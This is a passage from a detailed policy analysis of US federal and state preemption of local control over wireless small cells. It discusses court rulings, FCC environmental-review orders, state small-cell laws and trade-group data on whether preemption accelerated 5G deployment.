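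A second Supreme Court decision gave cities a new chance to make such arguments. The Hobbs Act gives anyone who wants to overturn an FCC order 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to do so. Many courts had concluded that after that deadline, trial judges had to apply the order even if they thought it was wrong. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about junk faxes, the Supreme Court held that trial judges in enforcement suits are not bound by the FCC's interpretation. A city that a carrier sues today can therefore argue that the 2018 order misread the law, even though the deadline for challenging the order passed years ago, and many judges outside the western states will be free to agree.

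### Pennsylvania's two standards

Judges created the older significant gap test but never fully agreed on it. Some courts asked whether a carrier's site was the "least intrusive" way to fill the gap, while others asked whether it was the only feasible way.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was the first federal appeals court to replace that test with the FCC's. It did so in *Cellco Partnership v. The White Deer Township Zoning Hearing Board* (2023), a case about a four-mile stretch of Interstate 80 where Verizon's customers lost calls. A state moratorium kept towers out of the surrounding forest, so Verizon leased part of a 1.9-acre private lot for a 195-foot tower. The township required a tower to stand farther from every lot line than its height plus 10 percent, which came to about 219 feet for this tower with its antenna. A 1.9-acre lot of any shape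 is too small for that. Verizon asked for exceptions, called variances, and the zoning board refused.

Verizon won under both tests. It had a clear gap, and it had considered other sites and designs in good faith. The judges still adopted the material inhibition test under *Chevron*. Their older test was not based on unambiguous statutory text, so the FCC's reasonable alternative displaced it. They also gave two reasons of their own for adopting it. The phrase "effect of prohibiting" appears in both section 253 and section 332, and courts normally give the same words the same meaning in neighboring provisions. A gap test also fits poorly with an industry that now builds mostly to add capacity.

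On July 1, 2026, the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania declined to follow that decision in *G. Abdulhay v. Upper Macungie Twp. ZHB*. A zoning board had allowed Verizon to build a 190-foot tower in a rural district with a 50-foot limit, and neighbors appealed. The court first held that Verizon did not qualify for a variance under state law because its hardship was poor phone service. State law requires a hardship arising from the land itself, such as an odd shape or a steep slope. The tower could therefore stand only if federal law required the board to allow it.

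On that question, the majority refused to rely on the Third Circuit because that court's reasoning had rested on deference. It returned to the significant gap test, which judges had developed without the FCC, with one change in the carriers' favor. It rejected some courts' rule that a city could refuse a tower because a rival company already served the area, which it thought would harm competition. Verizon still won, because its engineers testified that no other location or lower height would work and the neighbors offered no contrary evidence.

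President Judge Renée Cohn Jubelirer agreed with the result but called the revived test outdated because it came from cases about whether mobile users could reach "land-lines". In her view, *Loper Bright* does not let a court dismiss an earlier decision merely because it mentions *Chevron*. The Third Circuit had compared the two readings and explained why the FCC's fit the statute better, which is what judges must do under *Loper Bright*. Her criticism seems right on this point, because the majority set the Third Circuit's decision aside without explaining why that decision's reading of the shared phrase was wrong.

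The two courts disagree less than they seem to, because the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania counts weak signals and other "conditions necessitating service improvement" as gaps in service. The main difference is that its test still requires the least intrusive site. Land-use lawyers Malik and Jewart wrote in August 2026 that the disagreement shows how uncertain the law has become since *Loper Bright*. A zoning board could now lose in court whether it refuses or approves the same tower. If it refuses a site that is useful but not the least intrusive, the carrier can sue in federal court under the FCC's test. If it approves that site without a hardship to the land, neighbors can appeal in state court under the older test.

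### T-Mobile's sixteen years in Roswell

In May 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, rejected both tests for individual refusals. The case, *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell*, concerns a single tower in a suburb of Atlanta.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | T-Mobile applies to build a 108-foot tower on 2.8 acres of vacant residential land |
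| 2010 | Roswell refuses, and T-Mobile sues |
| 2013 | The appeals court overturns a ruling that the city failed to give its reasons in writing |
| January 2015 | The Supreme Court rules for T-Mobile because the city gave its reasons too late |
| After 2015 | The trial judge finds enough evidence for the refusal but also an effective prohibition, and sends the application back because the evidence is six years old |
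| 2017 | Roswell refuses again |
| 2024 | Roswell appeals after the trial judge orders it to issue every permit |
| May 2026 | The appeals court cancels that order and returns the case to the trial judge |

The Supreme Court's role was narrow. It held that a city can give its reasons in a document other than the refusal letter, such as the minutes of the meeting, if that document is available at essentially the same time. Roswell published its minutes 26 days after the letter, which left T-Mobile four days to decide whether to sue.

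In the last appeal, both sides argued about how to apply the significant gap test, but the judges asked whether refusing one permit is "regulation" at all, which neither side had raised. The Act says that local "regulation" of wireless sites may not have the effect of prohibiting service. The judges consulted dictionaries and concluded that to regulate means to control by rule. A board that turns down one tower applies a rule but does not make one. They found support in the rest of section 332(c)(7), where Congress wrote "decision" when requiring written reasons for a refusal and "regulation" when limiting the substance of what cities can do.

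The judges also argued, on practical grounds, that a refusal at one site cannot by itself prohibit service, because the carrier might build at another. To know whether other sites are available, a court has to look at the city's rules. Other courts had dealt with this by asking how hard a carrier must search for alternatives, and the judges thought those courts had been making up law.

T-Mobile objected that no court had read the Act this way in the thirty years since Congress passed it. Its more serious objection was that the ruling would make the law largely ineffective, because a city could write a vague ordinance, leave every decision to its council's discretion, and refuse towers one at a time without adopting a rule that a carrier could challenge.

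The Eleventh Circuit said that if its reading defeats what Congress wanted, Congress can amend the statute. It also said that a city's rules include unwritten ones, so a carrier can sue if it can prove that a permissive ordinance is "a fig leaf" for a ban. For example, a carrier that had been turned down at sites A, B and C, and could show that it would probably be turned down at D, E and F, might have a case.

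This does answer the claim that a city could escape review entirely, but carriers still face a slow and difficult process. T-Mobile spent sixteen years on one site. Under the new approach it would normally need several refusals first, and the judges acknowledged that the burden would be "heavy". Applicants also cannot expect compensation for the delay, because the Supreme Court held in *City of Rancho Palos Verdes v. Abrams* (2005) that they cannot use the federal civil rights statute to seek damages from cities that violate section 332(c)(7).

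A carrier might have a usable signal throughout a suburb, want a small cell to relieve congestion, and be refused once. In Philadelphia's federal court, it could win by showing that the refusal imposes unreasonable costs. Under the traditional gap test, it would probably lose because customers can already connect. In Atlanta's federal court, it could not bring an effective prohibition claim over that refusal alone.

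The carrier in Atlanta could still sue over delay, a failure to give reasons, insufficient evidence or a refusal based on radio emissions. The ruling interprets only section 332 and does not discuss the FCC's 2018 interpretation. The judges said the argument for including individual refusals might be stronger under section 253, but left that question for another case. The ruling casts doubt on the FCC's presumption that a city which misses a small cell deadline has effectively prohibited service, since a single late decision is even less like a rule than a single refusal.

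### Environmental and historic review

Antennas can also face federal reviews, which are separate from local approval. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of "major federal actions". The National Historic Preservation Act requires them to consider how federal "undertakings" affect historic places, and to consult Native American tribes that attach religious or cultural importance to those places. The FCC had applied both laws to many privately built antennas because they use radio licenses it issues.

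Brendan Carr recalled in his *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2025) that these reviews were his first target when the FCC's chairman put him in charge of small cell policy in 2017. In March 2018 the agency exempted most small cells from both. It argued in an order published in the Federal Register (2018) that the laws apply only where the federal government has enough control over a project. The FCC had that control over towers that must be registered with it, and over other sites where it had kept a limited power to approve construction. It gave up that power for small cells, saying that using it no longer served the public interest.

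Tribes, preservation groups and environmental groups sued. In *United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the exemption as arbitrary. The court found that the FCC had not justified its confidence that small cells pose little risk to religious, cultural or natural sites, even though it expected companies to build vast numbers of them and the exemption mattered most for those that needed new construction. The agency had also failed to weigh the benefits of the reviews against their costs. The court upheld other parts of the order, including a rule that companies need not pay the up-front fees some tribes charged to review sites.

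Two years later, in *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), the same court held that the FCC had not adequately explained its decision to keep its 1996 limits on radio emissions, particularly in light of evidence about harms other than cancer. Montgomery County, Maryland, had argued in the Ninth Circuit that the agency should have reexamined those limits before it promoted 5G, but the judges there dismissed the point as moot because the FCC had by then reviewed the limits and kept them. The D.C. Circuit left the limits in force while the FCC reconsidered, so cities still could not reject a compliant antenna because of its emissions.

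The FCC returned to environmental review on September 30, 2026, this time with the help of a 2023 act of Congress that defined a major federal action as one under "substantial Federal control and responsibility". The draft order that the agency published before the vote, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), concludes that a radio license does not meet that definition. A license lets a company use certain frequencies, but it does not approve a tower or determine where one goes. Many license holders build no towers. By one estimate cited in the draft, three tower companies own 100,000 of the country's 185,000 cell towers.

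A group of state attorneys general replied that the FCC has control because it can revoke a license. The agency answered that revoking a license stops the transmissions but leaves the tower standing. This argument is harder to attack than the one the agency made in 2018 because it no longer depends on weighing the public interest. But it depends on what "substantial" control means, which a court may want to decide for itself after *Loper Bright*. The FCC also says in the draft that state and local governments have more control over towers than it does, while separately proposing to reduce that control. The two positions are compatible, since limiting a city's reasons for refusing a tower is different from choosing its site, but opponents will probably cite the first to oppose the second.

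The change takes effect on December 17, 2026, according to *The FCC Just Erased Environmental Review for Most New Cell Sites* (Gayed, 2026). Towers that must be registered with the FCC, mainly very tall ones and those near airports, still need environmental review. The FCC estimates that about 13,262 large cell sites a year will no longer need it, saving $31.5 million, or roughly $2,400 per site. The industry had put its compliance costs at more than $2.2 billion over ten years, about seven times what the FCC's annual figure implies for that period. Part of the difference is that the industry's number also covers historic review, which the FCC has not removed.

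The agency is asking whether issuing a radio license should count as an "undertaking" under the historic preservation law. It also plans to discuss possible changes with tribal leaders, according to Law360's *FCC To Consult With Tribes On NHPA Rules Covering Telecom*.

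## State laws that limited cities further

About 20 state legislatures had passed small cell laws by the time the FCC limited small cell fees in September 2018. Many of these laws limit cities more than the FCC's order does, because a legislature has powers over its cities that Congress and the FCC lack.

### Why a state can go further than Congress

Unlike Congress, a state legislature can give orders to a city's staff. It can set the rent on a city's light poles, give the planning office a deadline, and declare the permit granted if the office misses it. The US Constitution gives cities little protection against their own state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court treated them as subdivisions that a state may reshape or abolish. Jonathan Adelstein, then head of the Wireless Infrastructure Association (WIA), a trade group, told Fierce Network that states could write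 detailed zoning rules that "go beyond the broad scope of the FCC's authority".

State constitutions vary in how much they protect cities. Under Dillon's Rule, a city has only the powers the state has given it. Home-rule states give cities broad authority, but *The Double-Edged Sword of Preemption* (Barth, 2019) explains that their legislatures can still preempt local law. Barth also cites a National League of Cities finding that preemption is most common where one party controls both legislative chambers and the governor's office, as was the case in 34 states in 2017.

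Home rule can be weak, as in Texas, where a 2023 law stops cities from passing ordinances in whole areas of policy unless the state has expressly allowed it. A trial judge held the law unconstitutional, but an appeals court reversed that decision in July 2025, partly because the cities had not been concrete enough about the law's effects, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Because home rule can be weak, cities fighting small cell laws relied mostly on a governor's veto, a rule about how legislatures pass bills, and a ban on giving away public property.

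### How many states passed laws, and what the laws require

In *Public Chapter 819, Acts of 2018 (Small Cell)*, a memo to the Tennessee commission he directed, Lippard (2019) counted 28 states with small cell laws. The laws all dated from 2014 or later, and legislatures had passed or amended every one in the previous three years. Ohio and Kansas acted in 2016, and by April 2017 legislators had introduced bills in at least 19 more states.

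Other sources also counted 28 states in 2019, but their lists differ. WIA's *28 States Passed Small Cell Legislation for 5G Deployment* (2019) includes Montana and Nevada, while The National Law Review, a legal news site, lists Missouri and Nebraska instead. Together the lists name 30 states. An unsigned website, *State Regulations*, reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks state bills, had counted more than 30 by 2022. That report is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the combined list.

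The table compares two of these laws with the FCC's order.

| | Texas (2017) | Michigan (2018) | FCC order (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a city require zoning approval for a small cell on a street? | Generally no | No, if the equipment meets size limits | Yes, within the deadline |
| Yearly charge per small cell | $250, plus $20 on a city pole | Up to $125, depending on the pole | $270 presumed lawful; more if the city proves higher costs |
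| Days to decide, existing structure | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Days to decide, new pole | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| If the city misses the deadline | Application counts as approved | Application counts as approved, but the company must give notice before building | Company may sue |

The top and bottom rows matter most. Under both state laws, a company that meets the written standards can build without persuading a zoning board, and a city cannot delay the project by failing to respond.

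Some states set much lower charges. West Virginia lets cities charge $25 a year for using the right-of-way and $65 a year for attaching to a pole, according to Fierce Network's *West Virginia is 22nd state to adopt rules for 5G small cell*. A city there with 200 small cells on its poles would collect $18,000 a year, a third of what the FCC presumes lawful.

Cities did get some concessions. A 2019 Wisconsin bill required companies to cover a city's liability for injuries and damage caused by their equipment, according to the legislature's analysis. Texas cities can keep new small cell poles out of parks, but only on land they have formally zoned or designated as a park, Dallas city attorney Don Knight (2025) warns colleagues in *Emerging Right of Way Issues*.

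### California: a veto that bought eleven months

The carriers suffered their worst statehouse defeat in California, where Governor Jerry Brown vetoed Senate Bill 649. The bill would have made small cells a permitted use in rights-of-way throughout the state, leaving cities to issue only building permits or encroachment permits, which allow work in the street, according to RCR Wireless News' *California Governor Jerry Brown vetoes small cell bill*. It would also have capped yearly fees at $250 per small cell, according to BroadbandNow's *Obstacles To 5G Small Cell Deployment*. CTIA, the wireless carriers' trade association, made the bill a top priority. Some 300 California cities opposed it, according to the Benton Institute's *Wireless Carriers suffer major blow as small-cell bill vetoed in California*.

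The bill passed both chambers in September 2017, and Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it on October 15. In his veto letter, Brown (2017) agreed that there was "something of real value" in deploying the technology quickly, but he wanted "a more balanced solution" that respected cities' interest in managing their streets.

Legislators could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB649* lists 22 and 46 votes in favor, so the sponsors would have needed 13 more. The deadline for considering the veto passed in March 2018.

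The cities' victory on fees lasted eleven months, until the FCC's order of September 2018, which applied in every state. The order's presumed level of $270 was only $20 above the figure in the bill. California cities did keep the power to hold hearings and judge each site on its merits, which the bill would have taken away.

### Ohio: small cells in a pet store bill

Ohio's first small cell law began as S.B. 331, a bill to regulate pet stores and the dog breeders who supply them. The state Senate passed it in May 2016. The House did little with the bill until December, when it added a ban on local minimum wages, penalties for cockfighting, and limits on cities' control over small cells. Governor John Kasich signed it less than two weeks later.

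Ohio's constitution provides that "No bill shall contain more than one subject". The rule is meant to prevent logrolling, in which legislators combine proposals that could not pass separately. Courts strike down only laws that flagrantly violate it. Fifty municipalities sued in Columbus to overturn the small cell provisions.

The state and CTIA, which joined the case as a defendant, answered that the bill had a single subject because it replaced varying local business rules with uniform state ones. The trial judge rejected this argument in June 2017, and judges in Cleveland, Cincinnati and Toledo reached the same conclusion. Pet sales and antennas have little in common, and the state's argument would let a legislature add almost any topic of statewide interest to any bill. A judge in Summit County disagreed, finding that the bill's one subject was limiting the power of cities. That is an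 accurate description of much of the bill, but using it as a legal test would let a legislature pass any number of unrelated preemptions in one bill.

The legislature then solved its problem by passing small cell rules again in a separate law, which took effect on August 1, 2018. In *Bexley v. State* (2019), the Ohio Court of Appeals treated the dispute over the original provisions as moot and vacated the Columbus ruling. It also faulted the trial judge for striking down the minimum wage and employment provisions, which the cities had not challenged. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and Cleveland had already done much the same. In the Toledo case, however, the appeals court decided the main question and held the whole bill unconstitutional.

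The Columbus plaintiffs therefore won a reprieve of about fourteen months. They had also argued that the law violated home rule and took their property without compensation, but the case ended without a ruling on either claim. A one-subject rule can force a legislature to vote openly on preemption, but it can't stop a preemption law that has the votes to pass.

### Texas: nine years against the wrong defendant

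Texas's S.B. 1004, passed in 2017, created the $250 limit shown in the table. An industry analyst who gave evidence for the cities put the market value of a small cell's place on a Texas street at $1,500 to $2,500 a year. The Texas Municipal League also objected that cities would have to open their street signs, traffic structures and street lights to antennas, according to Route Fifty's *Legal Shootout at the Broadband Corral* (2018).

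McAllen and more than 20 other Texas cities sued in August 2017, and the group later grew to 58. They claimed that the law would cost cities over $800 million a year, according to Courthouse News. That figure is hard to believe. Even if cities lost $2,250 a year on each small cell, the top of the analyst's range, Texas would need more than 350,000 small cells for losses to reach $800 million. The wireless industry was then planning about 250,000 for the whole country.

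The legal argument was stronger than the estimate. The Texas constitution's Gift Clauses bar the legislature from letting a city give public money, or any "thing of value", to a private company. The state replied that a company paying $250 has not received a gift. The trial judge sided with the state on S.B. 1004.

The Texas Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in *City of McAllen v. the State of Texas* (2024). Texas precedent requires that a city receive "sufficient" value, though not full value, so some payments above zero must be too small. The state could not explain why its theory would not allow a payment of one cent on the dollar, and the judges found no case that settled whether 10 percent was enough. Since the state had offered no evidence about market value, the judges had to assume the cities' figures were right, and they sent the question back for a trial.

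The same lawsuit covered a 2019 law, S.B. 1152, under which a company that provides both telephone and cable service pays only the larger of the two fees it used to owe. Houston reported that one provider paid the city more than $10 million for its telephone lines in 2019 and nothing in 2020, though the provider still used the streets for those lines. The trial judge had struck down S.B. 1152.

On June 5, 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas set aside all of these rulings. In *The State of Texas v. City of McAllen* (2026), it dismissed the case because the cities had "sued the wrong defendant". No state official had threatened to enforce the laws against them. Each city's dispute was with the companies using its streets, and a judgment against the state would not have made any company pay more. The justices did not address the Gift Clauses, and the appeals court's opinion no longer counts as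 precedent.

Both laws remain in force, but the constitutional question is still open. The justices suggested that the cities sue the companies instead. That would be slower, because each judgment would bind only the companies in that case, though a win on appeal would guide other Texas courts. Knight, who also chairs a coalition of Texas cities on utility issues, had told Communications Daily (2024) that other states might look to the case because such laws are "very common throughout the states," but they now have no ruling on the constitutional question to follow.

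### How the bills spread and shaped the federal fee levels

So many similar laws in so few years suggest a common source. The Utilities Technology Council (2018), which represents utilities that own many of the poles, noted that the bills took the same basic approach of faster permits and capped fees, and called them "a coordinated effort by the communications industry". The council had its own interest in opposing the bills, but their texts partly support its claim. Utah, Illinois and Nebraska all named their laws the Small Wireless Facilities Deployment Act, which suggests a shared draft, although legislators also copy from other states without help from lobbyists.

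The industry lobbied openly. In 2017 a CTIA representative told a Washington state senate committee that the industry needed broad access to public property for the quarter of a million sites it planned. Connecticut Public (2017) reported that the industry was making the same case in statehouses across the country. *State Regulations* traces many of the laws to a 2017 resolution from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which state legislators and companies write model policies together. But a resolution only states support, and the website does not show who drafted each bill.

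This strategy appeals to carriers because one vote in a state capital can replace negotiations with hundreds of councils. Gerry Lederer, a lawyer who advises local governments, also saw state law as the priority. According to Route Fifty's *5G Preemption Is Coming*, he told county officials to "win the battle at the state level" before they worked on their own ordinances.

The FCC then used state small cell laws to help justify its national fee levels. In its 2018 order, the agency cited those laws, observed that its levels might be higher than many states already allowed, and concluded that cities would rarely have good reason to charge more. Its figure of $270 a year equals the total Texas allows for a small cell on a city pole.

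The state caps are weak evidence of what a city spends on inspecting poles. Legislators bargained over them while carriers pressed for low numbers, so the caps reflect what was politically acceptable. Judge Bress made a similar objection in *City of Portland*.

Federal rules also influenced state law. Adelstein predicted that the 2018 order would encourage more states to act, and WIA's *States are Acting on Permitting Reforms for Wireless Infrastructure* later described several states writing FCC permitting rules into their own statutes. In Tennessee, cities wanted the state to follow the FCC. State law, as set out in the Tennessee Code's *Uniform local authority fees for deployment of small wireless facilities* (2018), capped application fees at $100 each for the first five small cells and $50 for each additional one. An application for 20 would have brought in $1,250, compared with $2,000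 at the FCC's level. The legislature rewrote its caps in 2021, and the Tennessee Municipal League (2022) asked it to raise fees to match the federal order. The cities had to ask because the FCC's levels do not entitle a city to charge more than its state allows.

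## Whether preemption sped up deployment

By the end of 2018, carriers had most of the federal and state rules they had asked for. They had argued that slow permits and high fees were holding back a network that needed hundreds of thousands of small cells. If they were right, they should have built noticeably faster afterwards. The FCC says they did, relying on figures from the industry's trade associations. Those figures show a burst of building in 2019 and 2020, but they can't show how much of it the rules caused.

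### The claim and the counts

"Those reforms worked," Carr said in September 2025, when the FCC proposed further limits on cities. He said the number of cell sites had "more than doubled" since 2018 and that, within two years of the reforms, investment in wireless infrastructure had surpassed the previous seven years combined.

CTIA's annual survey of carriers supports neither statement. CTIA (2024) counted 432,469 working cell sites at the end of 2023, 24 percent more than in 2018. Only small cells doubled, growing by 110 percent between 2018 and 2024, according to CTIA's *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025). Carriers invested about $59 billion in 2019 and 2020, compared with about $207 billion in the seven years before. Carr may have had a different CTIA figure in mind. According to Fierce Network's *U.S. counts more than 417K cell sites as of 2020*, carriers added 67,871 sites in those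 two years, more than in the previous seven years combined. The FCC's notice, adopted the day Carr spoke, gives the 24 and 110 percent figures correctly.

The table combines the yearly totals from CTIA's *2020 Annual Survey Highlights* (2020) with later CTIA figures. A cell site here is one carrier's equipment at one location, so a single tower can hold several. The count has also included repeaters and some indoor systems, according to the FCC's *Input Market* appendix.

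| Year | Cell sites at year end | Net change | Carriers' capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 307,626 | +9,571 | $32 billion |
| 2016 | 308,334 | +708 | $26 billion |
| 2017 | 323,448 | +15,114 | $26 billion |
| 2018 | 349,344 | +25,896 | $27 billion |
| 2019 | 395,562 | +46,218 | $29 billion |
| 2020 | 417,215 | +21,653 | $30 billion |
| 2021 | 418,887 | +1,672 | $35 billion |
| 2023 | 432,469 | +13,582 over two years | $39 billion in 2022, $30 billion in 2023 |

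The best evidence that the rules sped up deployment is that 2019 had the largest one-year increase in a series going back to 2001. But growth had already picked up in 2017 and 2018, and the FCC didn't adopt its fee limits until late September 2018. State laws may explain some of that earlier growth. Growth nearly stopped in 2021, although the rules were still in force and the Ninth Circuit had just upheld most of them.

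The 24 percent figure also looks ordinary compared with growth in earlier periods. Cell sites grew by 15 percent in the five years to 2018 and by 26 percent in the five years to 2013. Carriers added about 20,500 sites a year in 2017 and 2018, compared with about 16,600 a year over the next five years.

Comparisons of deployment before and after the federal reforms depend heavily on the starting year. CTIA's *2022 Annual Survey Highlights* (2022) reports that 62 percent of the sites that carriers built from 2016 to 2021 came after the reforms, in half of the six years. But carriers added just 708 sites in 2016. Without that year, the period after the reforms accounts for 63 percent of the new sites and 60 percent of the time.

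Small cells are the better test, because the 2018 order was mainly about them. Judging by CTIA's growth rates, carriers had about 79,000 at the end of 2018. CTIA's *2023 Annual Survey Highlights* (2023) reports 125,000 in 2021 and 142,000 in 2022. Westling and Stout's *Reply Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (2026), which argues for stronger preemption, cites a CTIA figure of 166,264 for the end of 2024. The newest survey, CTIA's *Americans Used More Wireless Data in 2025* (2026), reports growth of nearly 120 percent since 2018, which would bring the total to roughly 174,000. So carriers added 15,000 or more a year until 2023 and about half as many a year after that.

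Small cells account for about nine-tenths of the growth in all sites between 2018 and 2023. This is consistent with the rules having helped, since they favored small cells. But these surveys have no small cell counts from before 2018, so they don't show whether small cell deployment sped up or continued as before.

Counts from WIA, the other main trade group, show no recent growth in small cells. WIA's *Wireless Infrastructure Association Report Reveals Industry's Critical Role in Fueling Economic Growth* put outdoor small cells at 202,100 at the end of 2023. Its *Wireless Infrastructure By the Numbers* reported 197,850 a year later, and the 2026 edition reported 198,100 at the end of 2025. Over the same two years, the number of macrocell sites, the larger kind, rose from 244,800 to 254,850. The trade publication Inside Towers, in *Outdoor Small Cells Grow with Escalating Mobile Data Demand*,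 estimated about 178,000 small cells in mid-2024, between the two associations' totals. The three evidently define a small cell differently, so their counts can't be combined into one series.

By any of these counts, carriers built far fewer small cells than the industry had forecast. *Small cells* (2019), a brochure from Crown Castle, which builds many of them, cited a 2016 projection that the country would need 800,000 by 2026. At the end of 2025, the country had about a quarter of that number.

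### The Corning study

The FCC's main numbers for the effect of lower fees came from the Corning study, which CMA Strategy Consulting prepared. According to the FCC's *Accelerating Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018), the Small Cell Order, the new rules would eliminate about $2 billion in unnecessary costs and so stimulate about $2.4 billion of construction, 97 percent of it in rural and suburban communities.

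The consultants took fees that companies had reported in earlier FCC filings and projected them across the country. They then calculated what carriers would save over five years if localities charged less. About 95 percent of the savings came from yearly charges and the rest from one-time application fees. From these savings, they estimated how many unprofitable neighborhoods would become profitable. The $2.4 billion is the extra capital that carriers would spend as a result. It can exceed the savings because a small reduction in cost may make a much larger investment profitable.

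The total savings depend on how many small cells carriers build. An earlier version of the study estimated savings of $2.1 billion, or $7,900 for each small cell, according to the Benton Institute's *Corning Report on Small Cell Fees* (2018). That implies about 266,000 new small cells in five years. By CTIA's count, carriers added about 78,000 in the five years after 2018. Even if the $7,900 estimate was right, the total savings would have been closer to $600 million.

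A week before the FCC voted, Lay (2018), a lawyer for Eugene, Oregon, objected in *Ex Parte Submission* that the consultants' study based its national estimate on unverified anecdotes from companies with an interest in the outcome. He also pointed out that yearly charges are operating expenses, whereas the FCC's argument was about limited capital budgets.

His main objection was that carriers would have no reason to spend the savings in places that were still unprofitable. If New York lowers its fees, a carrier earns more in New York, but a site in rural North Dakota loses as much money as before. The carrier might pay a dividend, buy back shares or acquire another company, as several carriers had recently done. If competition is strong, it might have to pass the savings on to customers. Lay also cited a June 2018 speech in which Carr conceded that cities like New York and San Francisco would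 get 5G almost regardless of what the agency decided.

Westling and Stout defend the FCC's reasoning. They argue that a carrier can raise only so much money, because lenders and investors limit the risk they will accept, so it ranks possible projects and builds the best ones. A fee above cost uses up part of that budget, so some of the lowest-ranked projects don't get built. This partly answers Lay's point about operating expenses, since a carrier deciding whether to build a site will count the rent it expects to pay there for years. For example, a carrier that pays $270 a year instead of Portland's $3,500 saves about $16,000 per site over five years.

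This argument is convincing for a city that lowers its fee but much weaker for other places. A carrier that is short of money will rank its projects, but the large carriers were spending heavily on acquisitions and dividends at the time. *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel* (2018) supports the shorter deadlines but dissents from the fee limits. It says that no carrier had told the FCC or Wall Street it would spend more in rural areas because of the order, and that $2 billion was at most 1 percent of the investment that next-generation networks needed.

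The Corning study's prediction is also too small to check against national totals. Carriers invested about $163 billion from 2019 to 2023, so the predicted $2.4 billion would be 1.5 percent of that. Their spending fell by $9 billion between 2022 and 2023 alone. CTIA's yearly figures would look much the same whether the prediction was exactly right or wrong by a factor of three.

### What else changed

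Carriers began launching 5G in 2018 and would have built many new sites over the next two years under any rules. The number of cell sites grew by 19 percent between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, as carriers rolled out 4G, and by the same percentage between the end of 2018 and the end of 2020. Growth almost stopped after both periods. The 4G period is not a perfect comparison, because the FCC had set its first permit deadlines in 2009. But those deadlines remained in force through 2013 and 2014, when the number of sites fell slightly overall.

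In March 2018, the same year it limited local burdens on small cells, the FCC also exempted most of them from federal environmental and historic review. A court struck down the exemption in 2019. Accenture's *CTIA Small Cell Deployment Regulatory Review* (2018) reports that carriers paid an average of $9,730 for each small cell that went through those reviews in 2017, more than the $7,900 that Corning's consultants expected carriers to save on each small cell over five years. Carr himself said in 2025 that the federal reviews had accounted for "an outsized share of deployment costs". Some of the record growth in 2019 may therefore be due to the exemption, which did not affect cities' powers.

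Other changes slowed small cell deployment and could hide a real benefit from preemption. The largest was carriers' shift from high-band to mid-band spectrum. Early 5G plans relied on high-band frequencies, which carry a great deal of data but travel only a short distance, so a carrier needs an antenna every few blocks. Mid-band frequencies carry less data but reach much farther, and carriers can transmit them from the towers they already use. Verizon and AT&T bought large amounts of mid-band spectrum, and T-Mobile already held some. All three found that upgrading existing macro sites could meet much of the demand. Westling and Stout estimate that about 250,000 sites were available for such upgrades.

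This shift explains why carriers spent a record $35 billion in 2021 but added almost no sites. CTIA noted that year that its site total left out new 5G equipment installed at existing locations. Section 6409, the federal provision that requires cities to approve modest changes to existing sites, probably helped carriers make these upgrades, but the site count in the table would not reflect that.

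T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 also reduced demand, since one company needs fewer sites than two. Crown Castle lowered its small cell forecasts for 2021 and 2022 partly because of cancelled Sprint orders, according to Crown Castle's *U.S. counts more than 417K cell sites as of 2020*, a summary of the Fierce Network story. But the company also blamed continued trouble with zoning and permits, more than two years after the FCC had tried to fix it. Crown Castle later halved its 2021 installation forecast to 5,000, explaining that carriers were concentrating on towers, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Gartner* (2021). WIA's consultants attributed the shortfall from 2020 to 2022 mainly to the pandemic, which changed where people used their phones, according to Light Reading's *US cell towers and small cells*.

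Small cells also cost more than carriers had planned, because of problems that permit rules can't fix. Each one needs electricity, and utilities often insist on a separate meter, which may not fit on a decorative street light. The city of Berkeley, California, estimated that trenching for conduit would cost $150 to $200 a foot. At that price, 100 feet of trench would cost two to three times what the Corning study expected a carrier to save on fees. Suburban poles also often have no fiber nearby. A macro site can spread these costs over thousands of customers, but a small cell serves only a few blocks.

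Westling and Stout, who describe most of these costs, conclude that the FCC should not treat the slow pace as a failure of its policy. That is reasonable, since carriers might have built even fewer small cells under the old rules. But the same reasoning weakens the claim that preemption succeeded. If spectrum, power and fiber determined how many small cells carriers built after 2020, then the start of 5G, rather than preemption, may have determined how many they built in 2019.

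### A comparison that would settle it

The FCC's 2018 order applied in every state at once, leaving no states without it for comparison. The state laws offer a better test because legislatures passed them at different times. A researcher could compare states that acted in 2017, such as Texas, with states that had no law until the federal order, measuring how many small cells per resident each group gained in between. California would be especially useful because the carriers had made its vetoed bill a priority, so they presumably wanted to build there as much as in Texas.

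A researcher would need site counts by state and month from about 2015 to check whether deployment was growing at the same pace in states with and without preemption laws before any law passed. Without that check the result would mean little, because carriers probably lobbied hardest in states where they already planned to build. The window for comparison is also short, since Texas's law took effect about a year before the FCC's order and a small cell can take many months to go from application to service.

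A second comparison is between cities that had charged high fees and cities that had charged low ones. The order forced large cuts on cities that had charged thousands of dollars a year and changed little in cities that had charged less than $270. If fees had been holding carriers back, the number of small cells should have grown faster in the first group after 2018. But according to the FCC, much of the benefit goes to other places, where carriers invest what they save. If that happened, the low-fee cities would have gained too, and the comparison would understate the order's effect.

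A third test would compare permit times in states that treat an application as approved when the local government misses its deadline with permit times in other states. The FCC's small cell rules lack that remedy, so these states still differ from the rest. If the remedy matters as much as carriers say, permits should arrive sooner in the states that have it.

Carriers have the data for all three, since they know when they applied for each site and when they switched it on. CTIA's annual highlights give only national totals, and the FCC cited two of those totals as evidence when it called its earlier rules successful in 2025.

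### Who causes the delay

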